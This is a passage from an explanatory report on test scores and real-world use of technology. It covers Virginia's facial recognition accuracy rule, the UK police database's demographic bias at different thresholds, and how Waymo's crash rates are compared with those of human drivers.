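| Search | Right person found, no threshold | Right person found, with threshold |
|---|---|---|
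| Arrest photos, database of 12 million | 99.87% | 99.35% |
| Arrest photos at least 12 years apart, 3 million | 99.61% | 97.14% |
| Border photos at least 10 years apart, 1.6 million | 98.78% | 93.18% |
| Kiosk photos against visa photos, 1.6 million | 94.90% | 75.88% |

In the second and third rows, the same software scores above 98 percent in one setting and below it in the other. It would have met the three-dataset rule either way, because it did well on enough of the easier searches. But a police force that relied on its 98.78 percent score and then switched on a threshold would miss nearly 7 in 100 people instead of about 1.

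### Why 1:1 scores say little about database searches

Virginia's other route to approval used a 1:1 test, which compares pairs of photos instead of searching a database. A 1:1 score measures how often two photos of the same person match closely enough to pass a threshold. In a search, the right photo has to match more closely than every other face in the database. A true pair can pass the threshold but rank below a lookalike, or miss the threshold and still rank first, so the 1:1 score can overstate or understate how well a system searches.

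False positives are even harder to carry over, because the chance of a false match usually grows with the database, as in the passport-gate example. As long as that chance is small, it roughly equals the 1:1 false match rate times the number of people in the database. Grother gave the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats, using an algorithm that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. Each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false matches. With a database ten times larger, they would produce about 50.

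The mix of people in the database matters as well. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs within the first group, 1 in 10 million within the second, and none across groups. The expected number of false positives per search is:

- First group: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2
- Second group: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008

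If the police search for 1,000 people from each group, they get about 200 false positives from the first group and 8 from the second. A buyer who knows only the overall 1:1 score can't predict these numbers, because they depend on who is in the database and who the police search for.

This arithmetic also doesn't work for every product. Some algorithms don't run a search as a series of separate 1:1 comparisons, and their false positive rate stays about the same as the database grows. NIST therefore says that those algorithms need their own 1:N tests for differences between groups.

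A 1:1 score is useful for ruling products out, since software that cannot match two good photos of the same person is unlikely to find that person among millions. Under its new entry requirement, NIST uses the score this way to decide which algorithms are worth testing on searches. Virginia's directive, however, allowed the 1:1 score in place of the search test. The label on the list also mixes the two tests. It combines "R=1, T=0", which describes a search, with "FNMR", the abbreviation for the 1:1 miss rate.

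### Matching the approved version to the one in use

The purchasing division did recognize that police might not be using the version that was tested. It approved numbered algorithms, such as idemia-011 and clearviewai-001, and told each police force to confirm with the vendor that it was running the same one. This was sensible because versions differ greatly. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon using four algorithms. Two from 2014 failed to match them, while idemia-011, from 2024, and a 2025 algorithm from another company found a strong match.

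Confirming which version of the algorithm is in use can be hard. The State Police bought their system from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company that used algorithms from another company, Rank One Computing. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) records that the algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance. It also shows that the State Police reported the same software version, 2.4.4, for 2023 and 2024, but listed the algorithm as RankOne-01 in one year and RankOne-015 in the next. This may be a typing error, but a member of the public could not tell which name to check against a list of approved versions.

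The directive did not require police forces to confirm their settings. Grother describes Clearview AI's product as starting with a threshold above zero, returning nothing if no face is similar enough, and letting the user lower the threshold to get leads. The qualifying score for clearviewai-001 came from a different setting if it used the 1:N route, or from a different task if it used the 1:1 route. Either way, premise 2 fails on the setting, even if the police have the right version.

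### What Virginia's police did

As far as the public record shows, hardly any of this affected investigations. When the legislature debated the bill in March 2022, one of its sponsors argued that the State Police were already using facial recognition and needed guardrails. The State Police later reported no use in 2022, 2023 or 2024. According to Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025*, they stopped using the DataWorks Plus system in March 2024, had not started using another, and ran no searches in 2025.

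No local or campus police department reported any use in 2023 or 2024 either. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services found this odd and surveyed 199 departments. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, three said they had used facial recognition. Two had withheld their reports to protect ongoing investigations, which the law allowed, and one had not known it had to report.

The 132 departments that had never considered the technology could give several reasons in the survey. Sixty-seven said they lacked the money, 57 had never thought of it, 37 lacked the staff and 22 did not expect it to be useful. Eight answers mentioned difficulty with the State Police's model policy or the reporting guide. The survey did not offer the accuracy rule as a reason, so it cannot show whether the rule deterred any department.

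The law required an analysis of how accurately the police identified people from different groups. With no reported searches to analyse, the department made no recommendations. Virginia's experience therefore does not show whether a 98 percent minimum makes police searches more accurate. The reporting duty ended on July 1, 2026, so the 2025 figures were the last it produced. The public will get a count of later searches only if police forces volunteer one or a new law requires it.

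### Other states and federal buyers

Other states have mostly tried to control when police may search. Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* compared Virginia's bill with several of them. Maine required probable cause and a serious crime for most investigations, while Virginia required only reasonable suspicion. A Massachusetts commission proposed letting only the State Police run searches, normally with a warrant and only for felonies. Washington barred police from identifying people because they had taken part in lawful activity. Such restrictions reduce the number of searches, and so the number of wrong candidates, regardless of the software's accuracy.

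According to the same article, 98 percent accuracy could still cause many misidentifications. By its calculation, an error rate of just 0.1 percent in Florida could put eight people a month under wrongful investigation. The worry is justified, but the true positive rate is the wrong basis for it because it leaves out searches for people who are not in the database.

NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, the federal rules for checking identity online, instead set a maximum false match rate. A draft revision tightened it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to sen.news' *NIST Biometric Authentication Accuracy Bar Rises*. Limiting false matches suits a 1:1 login because the danger is that an impostor gets in.

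A test can be designed around a specific use, as when NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) examined one-to-many recognition in airport transit. US border officials compare a traveller's live photo with a gallery of photographs, and an official checks the traveller's identity by hand if the system finds no match, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Many other public buyers treat NIST's results as a reference point, according to Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology takes top spot in NIST iris recognition evaluation*. These buyers can still consider which result fits their use, whereas a Virginia official mostly had to check whether the vendor met the statutory minimum.

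### The case for a minimum score

Virginia's rule had advantages over leaving each police chief to judge vendors' claims. NIST's results are public, and every vendor is tested on the same hidden images. A company that scores badly can't easily blame the test, as Amazon did with the ACLU's. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* reported that even some developers of the lowest-ranked algorithms found NIST's programme credible. A small police department with no statistician can apply a minimum score, which keeps out software that performs badly even on good photographs.

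Virginia required vendors to supply NIST benchmarks every year, which made them dependent on one laboratory. In the summer of 2025, soon after the directive, NIST put its face recognition tests on hold for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. A long pause could have left vendors unable to comply through no fault of their own.

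The more serious faults were in how Virginia used the results. The Security Industry Association, which welcomed the law, conceded that NIST's programme was not designed to set or certify an accuracy standard. It also noted that NIST already had "Investigation Performance" tests relevant to police work. The purchasing division could have required every vendor to take those tests on the hardest relevant photos. Instead it gave too much weight to the 1:1 results, and a company could win approval to sell Virginia's police a search system without entering the search test.

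## A test result and the setting in use: the UK Police National Database

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken equality law by never checking, either itself or through an independent tester, whether its facial recognition software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had challenged the force's use of cameras that scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable but said it did not excuse the force, because public bodies in Britain must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and cannot delegate that duty.

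The court had no clear evidence on whether the software was biased, so it made no finding of bias. It required police forces to look for bias but did not settle what they must do if they find it.

South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police then worked with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement laboratory, to test their software, NEC's NeoFace. In 2023 NPL reported no statistically significant difference in false positives between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black people more often than other groups. POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, gives 0.6 as the threshold for live systems, so forces could avoid the bias by keeping the threshold there.

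Police use a different system, the Police National Database, much more widely. It holds about 19 million photographs of people detained at police stations. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, phone or doorbell, and the software returns the custody photographs that most resemble it. Police call this retrospective facial recognition. They run about 25,000 such searches a month with an algorithm from the company Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's test of it. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the test in winter 2023.

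### One algorithm at five thresholds

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results. NPL used 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers. The Metropolitan Police had recruited the volunteers from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Some of the photographs were posed like custody photographs, and the rest were selfies or pictures taken with phones and digital cameras. NPL searched for these faces in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people.

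NPL ran 3,513 searches with another photograph of the volunteer in the database. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them, or 99.9 percent. Like Virginia's "T=0" scores, this figure does not measure false positives. NPL therefore ran 3,914 more searches with the volunteer's photograph removed from the database, and counted how often the algorithm returned somebody else with a score above each threshold.

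The table converts NPL's rates into expected numbers per 1,000 searches. The second column covers searches for people who are in the database, and the other columns give false alerts in searches for people who are not.

| Threshold | Right person found | False alerts: white people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
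| 0.80 | 990 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

The best-known figures from the test are false positive rates of 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people, 5.5 percent for Black people and 9.9 percent for Black women. These rates apply only at the 0.80 threshold, which NPL chose for its statistical analysis because the differences between groups were clearly visible there. At 0.85, the differences were too small to be statistically significant with this number of volunteers. Someone could therefore cite the same test to say that the algorithm was heavily biased at 0.80 or that it had no statistically significant bias in false positives at 0.85.

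As in Virginia, the ratio and the absolute difference lead to different conclusions about the bias. At a threshold of 0.80, Black people had nearly 140 times as many false alerts as white people. At 0.70 they had only about four times as many, so the ratio alone would suggest that lowering the threshold had made the system fairer. But the absolute gap grew from about 55 extra false alerts per 1,000 searches to 394.

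The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise. The white rate has a standard error as large as the rate and probably reflects a single false alert. The rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers, and its standard error of 2.6 percentage points implies a true value between about 5 and 15 percent. Even the bottom of that range is far above the 0.1 percent rate for white women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4 percent, so a buyer who saw results by race alone would not have known that women accounted for nearly all of the overall Black rate.

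At 0.90 the false alerts disappear, but the algorithm still performs unequally across racial groups. It found 98 percent of the Asian people who were in the database, 91 percent of the white people and 87 percent of the Black people. A missed match can be bad for the person, since police also use the system to identify people who are missing or dead.

NPL's results don't apply directly to police searches. The national database is about 100 times larger than the test database, which probably means more false positives at the same threshold. The test photographs were also mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many stills from security cameras. NPL warned that image quality affects the similarity scores, so police might have to adjust the threshold to suit their images.

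### Who bears the false matches

A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the submitted picture. The falsely matched person usually belongs to the same group as the one the police are looking for.

NPL estimated each group's share of the wrong top candidates if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them, using a threshold of 0.70. Black women make up about 1 percent of the arrests in its figures but would be 9 percent of the wrong top candidates. Asian men make up 7 percent of the arrests and would be 27 percent of the wrong candidates, while White men make up 69 percent of the arrests and would be 29 percent of the wrong candidates.

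NPL pointed out that who the police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. If police searched equally often for each of the six groups in the test, Black women would be 37 percent of the wrong top candidates instead of 9 percent.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The public learned of these results in December 2025, but police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed these events from police documents for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The chiefs learned from NPL's review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher threshold that significantly reduced the bias.

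The following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, the NPCC reversed the order. According to its documents, the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. In them, the NPCC acknowledges that the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but describes a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

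Home Office tests in 2022 had already shown more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups. The same tests showed that a 2021 update had increased correct matches sevenfold, which helps explain why police forces valued the system.

The Home Office published NPL's results on December 4, 2025. Police were running 25,000 searches a month, which adds up to over 300,000 between the reversal and publication. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said the next day that it had heard of the bias only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

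The police had a serious argument for the lower threshold. They treat a search result as a lead, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check, and officers are supposed to find other evidence before they act. Rejecting a wrong face takes an operator a few minutes, but a rapist may stay free if the software fails to return the right one. The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) says the technology can identify a suspect in minutes instead of about fourteen days. By November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the national database, according to the NPCC's documents.

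Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police resources. The absence of reported arrests is only limited reassurance, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match.

### Were the lost leads any good?

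The fall from 56 to 14 percent is in possible matches, whether correct or not, so how much the police lost depends on how many of the missing leads were correct.

NPL's test allows a rough estimate of how many searches returned only wrong faces. If its detection rates held in real searches and the higher threshold was 0.90, the strictest in the table, the software would still have found 92 percent of the people who were in the database. Only 14 percent of searches returned anybody at that threshold, so at most about 15 percent of searches (14 divided by 0.92) could have been for people in the database. At the old threshold, 56 percent of searches returned somebody, so at least 41 percent of all searches would have returned only wrong faces, which is nearly three quarters of the searches that had produced a "possible match".

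That estimate could be badly off, because blurred pictures produce lower similarity scores even when the match is right. The higher threshold may have removed many correct matches along with the wrong ones, in which case the forces' complaint would be justified. Scottish figures suggest, though, that most searches produce no match or lead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* recorded 57 positive matches or leads from Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24, or 1.5 percent.

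The police could have settled the question by rerunning, at the higher threshold, past searches in which investigators had confirmed the suspect's identity, and counting how many suspects the software still found. The NPCC instead cited the number of leads as its reason for the reversal. Counting leads does not address the finding that many of them are wrong and that the wrong ones mostly affect certain groups, so the NPCC gave the test too little weight, even though it had acted on the result for a month.

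An intermediate setting might also have been better than either extreme. On NPL's photographs, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.85 loses 16 correct matches per 1,000 and cuts false alerts for Black women from 99 to 12.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office wrote in its summary that at "the operational setting used by police" the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches. In NPL's results, the detection rate is 97.4 percent at a threshold of 0.85 and reaches 99 percent only at 0.80, so the police setting is probably about 0.80 or lower. NPL found large differences between groups at those thresholds. The Home Office gave no false positive rate for the police setting in its summary, and said only that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

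### What inspectors found in 2026

The Home Office's main defence was that trained people check every match. It asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how the system was working. In spring 2025 the inspectorate had already urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and not to close any investigation without one, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

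The inspectorate published its findings on November 11, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the report's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR is retrospective facial recognition). Some investigators did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made the results less reliable.

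These findings show that the Home Office could not assume human checks would cancel out the algorithm's bias, though they don't show that such checks usually fail. NPL had tested only the algorithm's output, not the checks.

The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Each of these photographs exposes someone who should not be in the database to false matches. Forces did not always log their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Without a log, a person who becomes a suspect because of a wrong match may never find out why, so the lack of reported wrongful arrests is even weaker evidence.

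CaraComp also reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,000 searches a month, close to the Home Office's figure for the national database. The 74 percent is well above the 2024 figure of 56 percent, perhaps because of differences in counting or a change in the threshold. It does not suggest that the police have gone back to the stricter setting, under which only 14 percent of searches returned a possible match.

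### The Essex pause and the replacement algorithm

Essex Police, by contrast, paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying potential risks to accuracy and fairness, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). It did so before the regulator arrived to audit the force. The decision was easier than the NPCC's, since one force can do without its cameras for a while, whereas forces across the UK rely on the national database. But Essex's decision shows that a force can treat a possible bias as a reason to stop and investigate. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the ICO called on police forces in August 2026 to act on its audit recommendations, which included checking accuracy and bias.

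The Home Office chose to replace the national database's algorithm. It bought one from the French vendor IDEMIA after a competition that took account of how the bidders' algorithms performed in its own test environment. NPL also tested this algorithm. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test says that at some settings the algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between groups.

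This is good news if police use those settings, but the same document says that policing can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", so police could again lower the threshold to get more leads. By November 2026 the Home Office had dropped the qualification about settings, and its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". NPL's results for Cognitec show why such a claim needs to specify a threshold. The Home Office had also expected the replacement to be in operation in 2026, but forces can't begin to roll it out until 2027.

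### The planned law

The UK still has no comprehensive statute on police facial recognition and no legal standard for thresholds. Forces check their systems' performance in different ways, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, said that police in England and Wales who claim high accuracy are "really just marking their own homework".

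On November 4, 2026, the government announced a law that would require rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) also proposed a single oversight body that could monitor compliance, enforce standards and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. A new statutory code of practice would set rules for all forces.

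An independent body with access to test results would fix one failure of 2024, when the regulator did not know about the problem. Compulsory testing alone would not have prevented the reversal, because NPL had already tested the algorithm and the police chiefs knew the results. To prevent a repeat, the code would have to require police to disclose the threshold they use, report error rates for each group at that setting, and give the oversight body reasons for any change.

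The government has not said whether the code will do this. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail in key areas. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would decide whether a particular application works and is acceptable, how national technical standards would emerge, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. The details should come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when Webster wrote on November 17.

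## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

The National Physical Laboratory was able to find bias in a police face recognition algorithm with a few thousand searches because the algorithm often makes mistakes at low thresholds. Fatal car crashes are much rarer. In the mid-2010s, about one person died on US roads for every 92 million miles driven. A driverless car can therefore cover more miles than any human drives in a lifetime and still provide little evidence of whether it is more or less likely than a person to kill someone.

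This makes driverless cars a hard case for premise 3, that a score comes with the right comparison and rests on enough data.

### Why researchers count crashes per mile

Engineers use ordinary benchmarks to develop driverless cars, such as sets of street photographs in which the software has to find every pedestrian. A good score on these benchmarks is only weak evidence that a car will avoid crashes. The software may miss a pedestrian in one image but find them a moment later, or it may find everyone and still brake too late.

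An average score can also hide failures in dangerous conditions that are rare in the dataset. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) compared ways of choosing test images for pedestrian detection. The "critical failure discovery" rate was 34.0 percent for random samples and 98.5 percent for images chosen for their risk, considering conditions such as darkness, glare and partly hidden pedestrians.

Crashes per mile measure how the whole car performs in real traffic, including how it responds to other people's mistakes. The comparison needs only the number of crashes and miles driven for driverless cars and for human drivers. The difficulties are getting enough miles and counting crashes the same way for both groups.

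### RAND's calculation of how many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety through driving data alone. Their study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was titled *Driving to safety* and used a human baseline of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose that driverless cars kill people at exactly this rate, F = 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. Because F is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−Fn). To be 95 percent confident that the cars are at least as safe as people, n must be large enough that cars with the human death rate would get that far without a death only 5 percent of the time:

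- e^(−Fn) = 0.05
- Fn = ln(20) ≈ 3.0
- n = ln(20) / F ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred driverless cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the US. If one person died along the way, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles in total to reach the same level of confidence.

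Even then, this would only show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Small improvements take much longer to demonstrate. If the cars were 20 percent safer, it would take roughly 5 billion miles of driving to show that they were safer at all. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before companies put the cars on sale.

A safety researcher objected on a mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. All developers of driverless cars take precautions that give some confidence in a car beforehand, and the useful question is how much driving adds to that confidence. The researcher accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove. The confidence justified after driving also depends heavily on the confidence justified at the start, which outsiders usually can't check.

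The formula works for any kind of crash, and it requires far fewer miles for common ones. If human drivers have 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, driverless cars would have to drive about 1.1 million miles without one to show a lower rate. Researchers therefore began by comparing injury crashes.

### Waymo's crash studies

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) compares crashes in the company's first 7.14 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with those of human drivers. The Waymo data come from crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human data come from police-reported crashes, with corrections for road type, vehicle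 type and underreporting.

Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 80 percent. The rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent lower. Waymo (2023) first announced these reductions as 85 and 57 percent. Waymo's injury rate is based on only four crashes, so the true reduction could have been from about 49 to 95 percent.

Kusano and colleagues extended the study to 56.7 million miles in 2025 and sorted the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later comparison of crash types, notes that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Injury crashes of this type fell by 96 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent.

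Waymo now updates the comparison on its website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are derived from Waymo's percentages. The intervals are approximate and don't account for uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
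|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers, and a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

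### What the data show about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's example, but RAND's figure is for miles without a death. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

The three crashes in that group still allow a rough estimate. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied Waymo's record for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. In and around four of Waymo's cities, they counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

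If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the evidence of an improvement is strong, because cars no safer than human drivers would have no fatal crashes only about 0.3 percent of the time. If all three were fatal, the evidence is weak, because such cars would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time. RAND's national rate would lower the expected number from six to about three, partly because it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. There could also have been more than three serious crashes, since Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not get the police report in time.

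Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulations only cover crashes that people had, so they cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

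Waymo's cars are very probably better than average human drivers at avoiding injuries. They are probably also better at avoiding deaths, but that claim is still based on only a handful of events.

### The insurance claims study

Insurance claims can be used to compare crashes whether or not anyone called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims against the company with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. Over Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles, property damage claims were 76 percent less frequent, and there were no bodily injury claims.

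The study's extension to 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. It also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety features. Against this group, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

Liability claims concern who has to pay, so they reflect fault more closely than crash counts do. But outsiders can't easily rerun the study, because insurers' data are much less available than police records. The study is also not fully independent, since Waymo employees co-wrote it.

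### How to build a human baseline

Estimating a baseline crash rate for human drivers involves many choices. In *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used police reports to build baselines for the areas where driverless taxis operate. Waymo's current figures use their method with later refinements.

They restricted the human data to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used, which excluded freeways. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

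Waymo next corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to include them. Without the correction, that rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The 32 percent is a national estimate, and the real share may differ from city to city.

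Finally, Waymo's human baseline gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Busy streets have more crashes per mile, so this can raise the human rate considerably. For San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, because they covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues' figures give 76 percent. The percentages differ less than the baselines do because Teoh and colleagues' method also gave Waymo a lower crash rate.

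### Which crashes count

Companies had to report even minor driverless-car collisions to NHTSA. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, Teoh and colleagues read the description of every incident from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. If two of the three researchers did not agree, all three discussed the case.

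They then compared the remaining crashes with human drivers' rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Their data, which cover about 50 million miles, give three very different results depending on which of Waymo's crashes count.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly worth reporting to police | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
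| Clearly or possibly worth reporting | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All crashes reported to NHTSA | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it counts Waymo's minor scrapes but only the human crashes that were reported to police. Teoh and colleagues used the middle row, which favours human drivers. That row's 95 percent confidence interval is 60 to 75 percent lower. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

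The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure was based on just two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

### Which drivers count

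The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA called this standard "way too low". There is a good case for a stricter comparison, because a sober parent deciding whether to put a child in a driverless taxi wants to know whether it drives better than they do.

Suppose, for illustration, that impaired and distracted people drive 10 percent of the miles and have 40 percent of the injury crashes. The other drivers then have 60 percent of the crashes in 90 percent of the miles, so their rate is two thirds of the average, or about 2.5 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 73 percent lower than theirs, compared with 82 percent lower than the average for all drivers. To match Waymo, a group of careful drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average.

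Nobody can yet properly calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard when it tests how its software avoids collisions, but Waymo has no crash rate for such drivers.

Professional drivers are another possible baseline. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hailing services. It found that test cars with a human supervisor had a crash rate similar to that of human drivers. Rates across all the human and driverless groups ranged from about 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, far above the police-reported rate of 4.06. Readers therefore need to know what counted as a crash to interpret a crash rate.

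The average driver is the right baseline for estimating how many injuries a city would avoid if driverless taxis replaced ordinary traffic, but is less suitable for deciding whether a driverless car is safe enough. Teoh and colleagues make the same distinction, and warn that a crash rate below human drivers' rate does not by itself make a service "safe".

### The RAVE checklist

Studies comparing driverless cars with human drivers involve so many choices that a company can pick the ones that make its cars look safer. To limit this, researchers from Waymo, IIHS, Cruise, Swiss Re and several universities wrote the *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for such studies. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.

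The checklist recommends that researchers use the same definition of a crash for both groups, match crashes with the miles in which they could have happened, and account for location, road type and driving conditions. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile, because miles per crash can mislead. An improvement from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over the same distance, while an improvement from 750,000 to 1 million adds just as many miles per crash but prevents only a quarter of the crashes.

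Kusano and colleagues assessed their 56.7-million-mile study against the checklist and published the results, and Waymo says the checklist is being developed into an international standard. The checklist makes studies easier to compare and criticise, but following all its recommendations does not settle how much safer than human drivers a driverless car should be.

### Company data, easy roads and changing software

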